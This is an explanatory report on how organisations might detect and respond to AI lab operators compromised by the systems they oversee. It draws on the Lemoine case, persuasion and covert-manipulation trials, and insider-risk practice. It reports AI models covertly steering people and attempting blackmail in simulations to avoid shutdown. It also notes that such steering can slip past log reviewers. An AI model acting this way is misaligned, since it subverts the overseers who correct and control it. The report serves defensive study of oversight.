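# Graduated responses to a human operator suspected of being compromised by an AI system

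## What a compromised operator is, and why the response should be graded

People who build, test and run AI systems have the authority to approve releases, mark safety tests, grant access and switch a system off. Many spend their working days talking to the systems they oversee, and such a system may come to influence how they use that authority. A graded response is a fixed series of steps for an organisation that suspects this has happened to one of its people, running from a private question to suspension and return to work. No AI lab appears to have published one. The nearest thing to a public precedent is the case of Blake Lemoine, a software engineer whom Google suspended and then dismissed in 2022, after he concluded that one of its chatbots was a person.

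### The Lemoine case

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group, where he tested whether LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications, Google's system for generating chatbots) gave prejudiced answers, for instance about particular religions. Lemoine, a Christian mystic priest, kept asking it about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in the interview for Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022).

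On 28 and 30 March 2022, Lemoine and a collaborator held nine conversations with LaMDA and edited them into a single interview, which he shared with top executives in April (CNN, 2022). The document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, was more careful than the headlines that followed. In it, Lemoine wrote that nobody could yet say definitively whether LaMDA was sentient, but that the question should be taken seriously. He later dropped this caution and told Wired, "I legitimately believe that LaMDA is a person," as quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

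Google first argued with Lemoine. A vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and the head of responsible innovation, Jen Gennai, rejected his evidence, according to *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022). Lemoine recalled that one vice president laughed at him. He then took the matter outside the company. Google said his actions included leaking confidential information, trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot, and talking to members of the House Judiciary Committee about allegedly unethical conduct at Google, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022). Lemoine disputed the part about the lawyer. He told Wired that LaMDA had asked him for an attorney, that he had invited one to his house, and that the chatbot had then retained the attorney, according to *Google's suspended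 AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022).

Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June. He went public after the suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022), though some reports, including Prater's, mistakenly say he published the transcripts first. His tweet linking to the interview dates from 11 June. Thubron's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient* reproduces the tweet, in which he called it "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". So Google, by its own account, suspended him for earlier disclosure to third parties, not for the post that made him famous. It dismissed him in July. In the statement that Engadget printed, Google mentioned 11 reviews of LaMDA and "many months" of discussion with Lemoine, and said it dismissed him because he had chosen to "persistently violate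 clear employment and data security policies".

Google did not cite Lemoine's belief as the reason for either step, but Lemoine tied the leave to the AI ethics concerns he had been raising. Kahn noted that Google had already forced out the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, which made any further suspension in that area more newsworthy. Confidentiality has a clear merit as a ground for action because an investigator can establish whether a document left the company, but can hardly establish what put a belief into someone's head. However, a response that waits for a breach comes too late to prevent it. The press accounts describe no step between the months of argument and the leave, such as a second reviewer for his work or a limit on his use of LaMDA.

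It is harder than it looks to establish whether LaMDA talked Lemoine into anything. He said the chats had persuaded him, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). If his account of the attorney is right, he also acted on a request from the system. In the interview, one of LaMDA's replies includes a request for a promise, and he promises to do everything he can to make sure that others treat it well.

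But the same interview contains evidence for the opposite reading. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, which nearly supplies the answer. Just before the promise, he explains that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that LaMDA is a person. In the transcript, then, his conviction comes before the request. Even this order is uncertain, because Lemoine and his collaborator sometimes rearranged the exchanges when they edited them, and because by his own account he had been hearing consistent messages from LaMDA for about six months. If anything changed his mind, it may have happened in conversations before March.

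Lemoine's history does not settle the question either. Years earlier he had chosen military prison over continued support for American operations in Iraq, according to YES! Magazine's *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (2023), so he was acting on conscience at great personal sacrifice long before he met a chatbot. He also showed doubt, asking in the interview whether he might just be "projecting or anthropomorphizing". Google's spokesperson said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else making such claims. That is decent evidence that LaMDA did not sway people in general, but much weaker evidence about Lemoine, because a person who is unusually easy to sway can look identical from outside to one who arrives with unusual convictions.

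Separating Lemoine from LaMDA also failed to show whether it had influenced him. He had no access to it while on leave, and he still thought AI systems were sentient when Futurism interviewed him in 2023. Either a lasting influence or a sincere opinion would explain this. By then he was also warning that AI was "incredibly good at manipulating people" (Bove, 2023, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*).

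### Definitions

An operator is anyone with authority over an AI system or access to it, such as a developer, evaluator, security engineer, manager or deployer. An operator is compromised when an AI system is steering their decisions about that system against their duties, whether or not they know it. Capture is the lasting form of compromise, in which the operator has come to side with the system. The suspect model is the system that the organisation thinks is doing the steering.

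The definition's reference to duties distinguishes compromise from ordinary persuasion. Suppose a model's output convinces an evaluator that a safety test is badly designed. She is doing her job if she tells her team lead, but she may be compromised if she quietly marks the test as passed. Steering does not require any intention in the system. A chatbot that continues every leading question in the expected direction could push someone a long way without having any aim. On this definition, Lemoine's disclosures went against his duties as Google understood them, but whether LaMDA steered him towards them remains open. Employees may also believe that they owe something to the public, or to the system itself, which makes disputes over AI welfare especially awkward to handle.

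An AI system can compromise an operator in several ways. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) sorts them into deception, persuasion and incentivisation, and splits incentivisation into inducement and coercion. The last column of the table is an inference from the paper's definitions and is not part of its scheme.

| Route | What changes for the operator | What the operator probably knows |
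|---|---|---|
| Deception | Beliefs about the facts, through a false statement or a selective omission | Very little; everything seems in order |
| Persuasion | Beliefs or values, through apparently valid reasons or through social, emotional or cognitive bias | That they have changed their mind, which they regard as their own judgement |
| Inducement | The rewards on offer for acting as the system's goals require | That they are breaking a duty for gain |
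| Coercion | The penalties for refusing | That they are breaking a duty, probably against their own wishes |

These differences affect how an organisation should respond. A deceived operator may stop as soon as a colleague supplies the missing facts, so a private question could be enough. Facts have less effect on a persuaded operator, as Google's months of discussion with Lemoine suggest, if he had in fact been persuaded. An operator acting under inducement has good reason to lie when asked. A coerced operator also has reason to lie but may badly want a way out, so the chance to report the problem without punishment could matter more than any amount of monitoring. Dassanayake and colleagues note that the routes often combine, and that some employees who take up an AI system's cause may be acting entirely in good faith.

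Other researchers define these categories differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns influence between AI agents, uses nearly the same scheme but has no separate category for inducement. In it, persuasion supplies material that the target reasons with, deception corrupts the target's factual premises, and coercion works through threats and penalties. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) nests the terms. Persuasion covers any influence aimed at changing belief or behaviour, manipulation is the part that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it forcibly narrows the target's choices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the boundary between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice.

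An organisation would never act if it first had to settle what counts as fair influence. Defining compromise by the operator's duties mostly avoids this problem, because a manager can check whether an approval followed the rules without judging whether the influence behind it was fair. That judgement is needed later, when someone has to decide how much blame the operator bears.

### Two neighbouring problems

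An AI system with its own authorised access to files and networks might also leak, sabotage or steal without persuading anyone. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that organisations deploying AI models in high-stakes settings treat the models as sources of insider risk, the risk of harm from those an organisation has trusted with access. The response to a model misusing its access is to contain it and revoke its permissions, and there may be no employee to question.

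Most American insider-threat rules refer to "a person", so Apollo Research sees a gap in how they apply to AI models. The gap doesn't extend to a compromised operator, who is a person. The official definition that the memorandum quotes covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes someone who sincerely believes they are doing right. A compromised operator is unusual because the influence comes from a tool that the employee has to use for work.

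The other related case is a person who misuses an AI system. An engineer who uses a model to help copy trade secrets for a competitor has formed the intention alone and is using the model as a tool. Ordinary misconduct procedures fit that case well enough. A rough test for telling misuse from compromise is whether the person would carry on without the model. The engineer would look for another tool, while a deceived operator would have no reason to continue. The test fails for capture, where the operator's new loyalty may outlast contact with the model. An organisation will often not know at first which of these problems it has, which is one reason to start with steps that presume little.

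### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive occurs when the organisation treats a sound operator as compromised. For example, an evaluator might lose her access for spending forty hours in a fortnight talking to one model, even though that was her assignment. A missed capture occurs when the organisation treats a compromised operator as sound. For example, a security engineer who has come to side with a model might give reasonable-sounding answers when his manager asks, and keep his permissions.

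How often each error occurs depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all operators who are compromised. No lab has published a base rate for its own staff, though experiments do measure how often AI systems sway their users. When the base rate is low, most operators flagged by a warning sign will not be compromised, even if the sign is fairly accurate.

Under a rule of doing nothing until there is proof, hardly anyone would be falsely accused, but proof of compromise may never come. Google had the logs of Lemoine's March conversations and months to talk to him, yet the cause of his belief is still a matter of opinion. A deceived operator will sincerely deny the problem and so pass any test of sincerity. Often the first conclusive evidence would be the harm itself, and some harms, such as the release of a model that should have stayed inside the lab, are very hard to reverse.

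Removing people on suspicion fails for different reasons. Most of those removed would not be compromised, and a disproportionate number of these would be people who work closely with a model for long periods, who are also best placed to notice when it behaves oddly. Other employees would soon learn not to mention that a model's argument had unsettled them, for fear of losing their jobs, and the organisation would lose the easiest warning to get. The rule would also give anyone with a grudge an easy way to get rid of a rival.

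An escalation ladder is a fixed series of responses, called rungs, each more restrictive than the last and each with a stated trigger. Suppose a manager privately asks an operator why an approval skipped a required test. If the answer does not explain it, a second person countersigns the operator's approvals for two weeks. If another unexplained approval turns up in that time, the organisation makes a temporary removal, taking the operator off sensitive duties while it examines the concern, without making a finding against them. Weak evidence therefore leads only to steps that do little harm to an operator who is not compromised, and each of those steps can produce better evidence. However, an operator who is compromised keeps some authority during the early rungs, so the ladder needs a way to skip rungs when the possible harm is both imminent and severe.

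Three practices addressed versions of this problem before AI labs did. Governments and their contractors run insider-risk programmes, which try to notice when a trusted person is moving towards doing harm and to engage with that person before it happens. Continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigations of security-clearance holders with ongoing automated checks, so that concerns can surface without waiting for a scheduled review. Airline crews train for a pilot losing skill or judgement in flight, sometimes so subtly that the pilot is unaware of it. Under their procedures, the other pilot takes the controls first and diagnoses the problem once the aircraft is safe.

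## Estimating how often AI systems sway the people who use them

No one has published a base rate for lab staff, so whoever sets the triggers on an escalation ladder has to look for an estimate elsewhere. Researchers have measured how far AI systems shift the opinions and choices of paid volunteers, and companies have measured how often consumer chats go wrong in particular ways. An operator is compromised only if the system pushes them in some direction, the push works, and they then make a decision about that system that breaches their duties. None of the studies covers all three steps, so none of their figures can serve as the base rate.

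### Open persuasion

There is plenty of evidence that AI systems' attempts to persuade people can work. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial in which 820 people debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of agreeing with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than for people who debated a human. If half of the people facing a human had moved towards their opponent's view, that increase in odds would bring the share to about 65%, not 91%. The confidence interval ran from 26% to 161%, so the trial is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage fell to 21.3%, which could easily be due to chance.

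A much larger set of experiments suggests that personalisation adds less to a model's persuasiveness than that result implied. This matters to labs because a model that works with an operator every day could learn a lot about them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared their views afterwards with those of a control group. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, while telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points under a basic prompt to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

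A shift of 10 points is an average, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. It could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way. An organisation looking for compromised operators cares mostly about the people who moved a long way.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuaded 6,923 people across four experiments. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and the gap persisted after the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. It closed only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 for the slowed-down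 version, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a concern for anyone whose job is to review long model outputs.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find language models no more persuasive than human communicators, and attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context. The comparison with humans matters little for a base rate, which depends on how much a model sways people compared with no persuasion at all, and for how long.

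The effects fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Effects on behaviour faded too. Straight after a chat with an AI fundraiser, people gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something neutral. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation.

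If these results carry over, a single conversation will rarely capture an operator, because capture is by definition lasting. But operators have many conversations, often with the same model, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

### Steering with a concealed aim

Trials in which the AI hides its aim are closer to what an organisation would worry about. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,242 people, 888 of whom took a ten-question quiz for money. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The quiz takers knew only that the partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

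When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when humans argued for it. People who took the quiz alone already got 29.8% of the questions wrong. Claude increased errors by about 15 percentage points and humans by about 8. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the model's overall advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance, but it was still better at misleading people.

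In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an assistant built on GPT-4o a secret reward for steering people towards bad options. The 233 participants chose between imaginary products, such as fitness trackers, or between ways of handling an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with a neutral one. The product figures are less certain because the paper's abstract gives 62.3% against 35.8%, while its results section gives 61.4% against 28.3%. The gap is large either way, but each group had only about 40 people and none of them was really buying anything.

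Giving the assistant a list of established manipulation tactics made little difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. Among those choosing products, 13% of people with the basic assistant and 29% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. An operator being manipulated in this way would often have nothing to report.

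Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports the largest test of this kind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. In one version they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The comparison group read cards slanted the same way. Tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of the model's policy responses in the first version and 8.8% in the second, but the two versions usually changed minds about equally often. A reviewer who searched the logs for these tactics could therefore easily miss conversations that changed someone's mind.

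The table presents the three trials in comparable terms. The Gemini rows use the version without instructions to manipulate and cover people who started on the opposite side. The percentages in these rows come from the paper's participant counts.

| Task and model | Ended where the AI was pushing | Comparison group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 30%, working alone | +15 |
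| Product choices, GPT-4o | 61–62% | 28–36%, neutral assistant | +27 to +33 |
| Emotional problems, GPT-4o | 42% | 13%, neutral assistant | +30 |
| Investments, Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 35%, slanted cards | +27 |
| Public policy, Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 31%, slanted cards | +14 |
| Health supplements, Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 46%, slanted cards | −6 |

The result in the last row could be due to chance. Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it less persuasive there, since participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Overall, a model that was trying to steer people changed the choices of between none and about a third of them, not counting those who would have made the same choice anyway. That is a high success rate, but people had little reason to defend these choices. No participant had a professional duty to resist, a colleague checking the result or a job at stake.

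### Rates from ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) avoided an artificial setting by studying real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. An example would be a chatbot confirming a user's belief in a government plot.

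Besides measuring the potential for distortion, the researchers looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They regard this as a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. Most of the users whose beliefs had shifted still held their new beliefs at the end of the conversation. These beliefs were mainly about conspiracies and surveillance, but some were about AI consciousness and corporate abuse, which are similar to Lemoine's concerns.

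Claude seldom invented these beliefs. In the most common pattern, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. That could still count as steering, but it is a different problem from a model carrying out a plan, and it depends much more on what the user brings to the conversation.

A rate per conversation cannot be read as a rate per person. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 operators, each of whom has ten conversations with a model on each of 230 working days. That makes 2,300 conversations per person and 2.3 million in all. At 0.076%, about 1,750 of them would be severe. If these fell at random, an operator's chance of having at least one during the year would be

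1 − (1 − 0.00076)^2,300 ≈ 0.83,

so about 830 of the 1,000 would be affected. But suppose instead that they all came from people who had such conversations half of the time. Each of those people would account for 1,150 of them, and the whole total would come from one or two operators. The same rate per conversation therefore fits both a lab where nearly everyone has had one bad exchange and a lab where almost nobody has a problem but one person has a serious one. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell these apart, because they examined conversations singly and did not follow users from one to the next.

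OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes the company made to ChatGPT with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. Alongside these changes, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

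Even these figures don't determine the yearly rate. If the same people show attachment every week, the yearly rate is also 0.15%, but if each week's cases are independent of the last, it is about 7.5%. Attachment is also not the same as compromise, since someone can be very fond of a chatbot and still report its faults.

Base rates taken from figures like these also go out of date quickly, because they describe particular models at a particular time. OpenAI said its October 2025 changes led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in feedback that Claude users chose to submit, but they could not say whether the models or the users had changed.

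### Whether a model would try

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the model what to argue for, so the results don't measure how often a model would start steering someone of its own accord. The best-known evidence on that is a set of simulations Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, with access to email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to threaten him, but the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

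Those are rates of attempted coercion in a scenario built to provoke it. There was no real executive, so they don't measure how often a person would give in. Anthropic has since reported rates at or near zero for later Claude models. This is encouraging, but less so than the drop from 96% suggests, since later models may score low partly because they recognise a famous scenario. In a version where Claude Opus 4 could decide for itself whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

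Blackmail is also the form of influence that an operator is most likely to notice. A blackmail test would not detect a model that left an inconvenient result out of a summary.

### Reluctance to switch a system off

An operator whose job includes shutting a model down may hesitate to do it even if the model gives no argument for staying on. In 2018 Horstmann and colleagues had volunteers complete tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took longer to switch it off than people who had heard no objection. That is a striking response to one scripted plea, but the volunteers had permission to leave the robot on, so none of them was breaking a duty, and some were probably curious or unsure what the experimenters wanted.

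Something similar happened on a far larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to. Users protested, some describing the loss of a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published soon afterwards, described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

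Attachment to the model did delay its withdrawal, but the pressure came from customers rather than staff. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI acted against their duties, and restoring a product subscribers want is an ordinary business decision. Many protesters also had practical reasons for objecting, such as work they had built around the older model. The episode is better evidence that customers can put pressure on a shutdown decision than that any operator was compromised.

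### From users to lab staff

Lab staff differ from paid participants and ordinary consumers in ways that pull in both directions.

Expertise probably offers some protection. In the 2026 persuasion trials, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more, a real but modest difference. Much of an operator's work resembles software development, and in the Claude.ai data fewer than 1% of conversations about software development had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

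However, Gemini was most effective in the investment task, possibly because conversation drew people into the technical details more than cards did. An evaluator who reads a model's long explanation of why an alarming test result is only an artefact may be able to check any one claim but not have time to check them all.

The effect of long exposure is harder to judge. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's wrong suggestions less often as the questions went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. After people stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their overall compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Familiarity might therefore make operators more sceptical. But this kind of learning depends on catching the system in an error, and operators have few chances to do that when the model is nearly always right.

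Some evidence links heavy use to worse outcomes. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and heavy users' conversations sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. Heavy use may have caused the trouble, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Neither explanation quite fits an operator who spends all day with a model because of a work assignment.

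Privileged access also has mixed effects. Unlike consumers, staff can read logs, rerun a conversation and compare versions of a model. But they may work with models whose safeguards are unfinished, and any system with aims of its own would gain far more from their approval than from a consumer's purchase. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a misaligned system could sway its auditors, but they did not test it.

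An average would also hide the fact that operators' risks are linked, because operators at one lab mostly talk to the same few models. The base rate might be close to zero for years and then jump within a single team when a new model starts to steer people. An estimate based on the earlier years would then be far too low, just when the organisation needed it.

No defensible range exists for the share of lab operators who are compromised, because the available figures, which run from 0.048% of conversations to about a third of participants in a trial, don't measure operators breaking their duties. An organisation can still check whether its ladder of responses would work sensibly under several assumed rates. It could use 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for ordinary times, and a much higher figure for a team whose model is already under suspicion on other grounds. These are round numbers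 chosen to be far apart, and no study supports one over another.

A lab could also collect its own evidence by having reviewers who had not used the model redo a sample of each operator's decisions and look for approvals that nobody can explain. If they checked 300 operators and found none compromised, the lab could be 95% confident that the underlying rate was below about 1%, using the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number checked. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operators. Both figures assume that the reviewers would recognise every compromised operator they checked, which is optimistic when the operator may have given good reasons for each decision.

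## Choosing the warning signs and who weighs them

An organisation needs warning signs, and people who can judge what they mean, because even an accurate base rate can't be used to identify which operators to worry about. Insider-risk programmes have worked on both for years, mostly with spies, thieves and saboteurs in mind. Their procedure for handling a report would suit an AI lab fairly well, but many of their warning signs would not.

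### How an insider-risk programme handles a report

American federal agencies with access to classified information must run an insider threat programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how they can meet the 26 minimum standards. The *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) gives similar advice to organisations of every kind, based on Carnegie Mellon University's collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents.

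The process starts when a colleague reports a concern or a monitoring system flags an event, such as a large download or a change to someone's administrator rights. Both go to a central team, often called a hub, which can also consult personnel and security files. Pooling this information helps because one office may have an ordinary explanation for something that looks alarming to another. If an employee suddenly starts opening unfamiliar files, for instance, the personnel department may know that she changed jobs last week. A small organisation can do this without special software. The Task Force accepts a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting.

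The team first checks whether the alert is accurate and what was going on at the time. If the concern passes a threshold the organisation has already set, the team opens a preliminary inquiry or asks trained investigators to do so. It then closes the case or chooses a response. A minor matter may go to human resources or to an employee assistance office, which helps staff with personal problems. A serious one may go to the police, or to the FBI if classified information may have reached a foreign power. The team records each step, works to deadlines and finds out how each referral ended, to help it learn which signs were worth following.

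Several professions share the work. Security staff know how people misuse access, personnel staff know the employee's history, and lawyers keep the inquiry within the law, including legal limits on monitoring. Behavioural scientists advise on motives and on how to conduct the inquiry. Gardner and colleagues recommend that many departments supply information but only a small core team analyse it, since every extra member makes a leak more likely. They also found that programmes worked best when they reported directly to the head of the organisation. Programmes inside human resources tended to focus on managing people, while those inside IT tended to focus on tools and data.

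An AI lab would need to add someone to the team who can read a model's logs and rerun its tests, and it would need to keep the suspect model away from the case. The National Insider Threat Task Force warns agencies not to share the details of their monitoring plans with the IT staff who install the software, because many of those staff have privileged access. At a lab, the suspect model may be able to read the internal chat or shared documents in which the team discusses the case. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) suggests using AI to summarise computer logs that may contain signs of insider risk. A team that did this would need to use a different model from the one under suspicion.

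Secrecy in investigations of employees is harder to justify when the subject is an operator deceived by an AI system. Gardner and colleagues warn that nobody can fully retract an allegation, because the people who heard it will remember it even if the inquiry clears the employee. They therefore advise investigators to hide an inquiry from its subject. To see when one accountant logged in and out, for example, they would request the logs of the whole accounting department and of another team. This makes sense for a thief, who would destroy evidence if warned, but less sense for a deceived operator, whom a private question may be enough to correct. The main danger of asking early is that the operator may immediately discuss the question with the model, so the team should copy the relevant logs before anyone asks.

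### The critical path

The best-known account of how an employee becomes a danger is the critical path, which Shaw and Sellers (2015) describe in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. It has four elements, which tend to appear in roughly this order:

1. The employee has a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
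2. Stress builds up, for instance from a bereavement, debt or a poor performance review.
3. Other people see concerning behaviour, such as security violations or arguments with colleagues.
4. The organisation responds badly, either by ignoring the behaviour or by handling it so roughly that the risk grows.

The risk increases as these accumulate. Very few employees ever show all four, and good handling can take someone off the path.

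The supporting figures come mostly from offenders who had already been caught. In a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. An unpublished analysis from 2010 found that 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% before they handed over information. These figures don't show how to find a spy, because most people who have worked anywhere for several years have had a poor review, a stressful spell or a quarrel. Without comparable figures for honest colleagues, nobody can tell how much these problems raise the odds of spying. Shaw and Sellers themselves acknowledge that nobody has firmly shown that they can predict who will do harm. A decade later, Martin and Mercer wrote that practitioners were still struggling to find valid predictors.

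Evidence about what other people knew is more encouraging. In a study of insider attacks on information systems in the financial sector, someone other than the insider had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. Coworkers had such information in 64% of those cases, or about one in five attacks overall.

The organisation's response bears most directly on an escalation ladder, but it is the element with the least evidence, mainly individual cases. An organisation can do too little, or do the wrong thing. After a violent episode by Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked an enormous store of secret documents to WikiLeaks, the US Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified information. An organisation can also be too harsh. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and began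 hacking the company several years later. He said he did it because security staff had been rude to him and humiliated him. That is a convenient excuse, but it is also quite believable.

Dismissal is the most common source of stress in the Carnegie Mellon collection, appearing in 375 incidents. This does not prove that dismissal causes attacks, since organisations tend to dismiss people who are already causing trouble. Similarly, Lemoine might have taken his evidence outside Google even if nobody there had laughed at it. Still, courtesy takes little effort, and a compromised operator who feels humiliated has one more reason to side with the model.

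### What Teixeira's colleagues saw

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who worked on computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence wing on Cape Cod. In the summer of 2022, when he was 20, colleagues saw him viewing secret intelligence on subjects such as American spy satellites and Russian generals' phone calls. A month later someone saw him writing on a Post-it note as he read. According to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023), some supervisors knew he should not have had the information and told him to shred his notes, but did not alert the proper authorities. He was still doing this in January 2023. The FBI arrested him that April for sharing classified material in chat groups on Discord, and he later pleaded guilty.

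The Air Force's inspector general concluded that Teixeira alone caused the leaks, but that his unit's silence was the main contributing factor. Three members of the unit knew of four incidents, three of them documented. According to *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023), they chose not to report the incidents because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general judged that a report to the right officials could have greatly reduced the amount of material leaked.

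The three understood their duty to report, according to Task & Purpose, so more training in the rules would probably not have changed their minds. They were not covering for a leaker either. The Department of the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* reports no evidence that his supervisors knew about the disclosures. It also lists inconsistent guidance on reporting, poor oversight of the night shift, and a tendency to treat access to a classified system as permission to read anything on it. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, including the wing's commander, who lost his post.

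This case is good evidence for a graded response, though it is only one case and hindsight makes its signs look clearer than they were. The supervisors seem to have thought their only options were to handle the matter themselves or trigger something drastic. They might have found it easier to report Teixeira if a report had led only to a conversation and a check of his downloads. Telling him to shred his notes destroyed evidence and left his access unchanged.

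Teixeira's opinions had also worried people. According to the Press Herald, one airman warned a commander that Teixeira "exhibited a fringe thinking perspective" and compared him to the Unabomber, a domestic terrorist. This warning was less useful than the Post-it note, though the two may look equally good in hindsight. Teixeira leaked documents, and the note-taking was direct evidence of that risk. The airman's warning suggested violence, so a commander who acted on it would have been looking for the wrong offence.

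### Why the classic signs may be missing

The five most common concerning behaviours in the Carnegie Mellon collection are going to work for a competitor, disgruntlement, suspicious foreign travel, a financial conflict of interest and theft of physical property. A compromised operator may show none of them, because the AI system doesn't need to pay the operator or meet them abroad, and the operator may like the job and the employer.

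Predisposition is also a doubtful guide, because a deceived evaluator means no harm. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," which may be true of people who do mean harm. But the volunteers whom AI systems steered towards wrong answers and bad purchases were, as far as anyone knows, ordinary members of the public.

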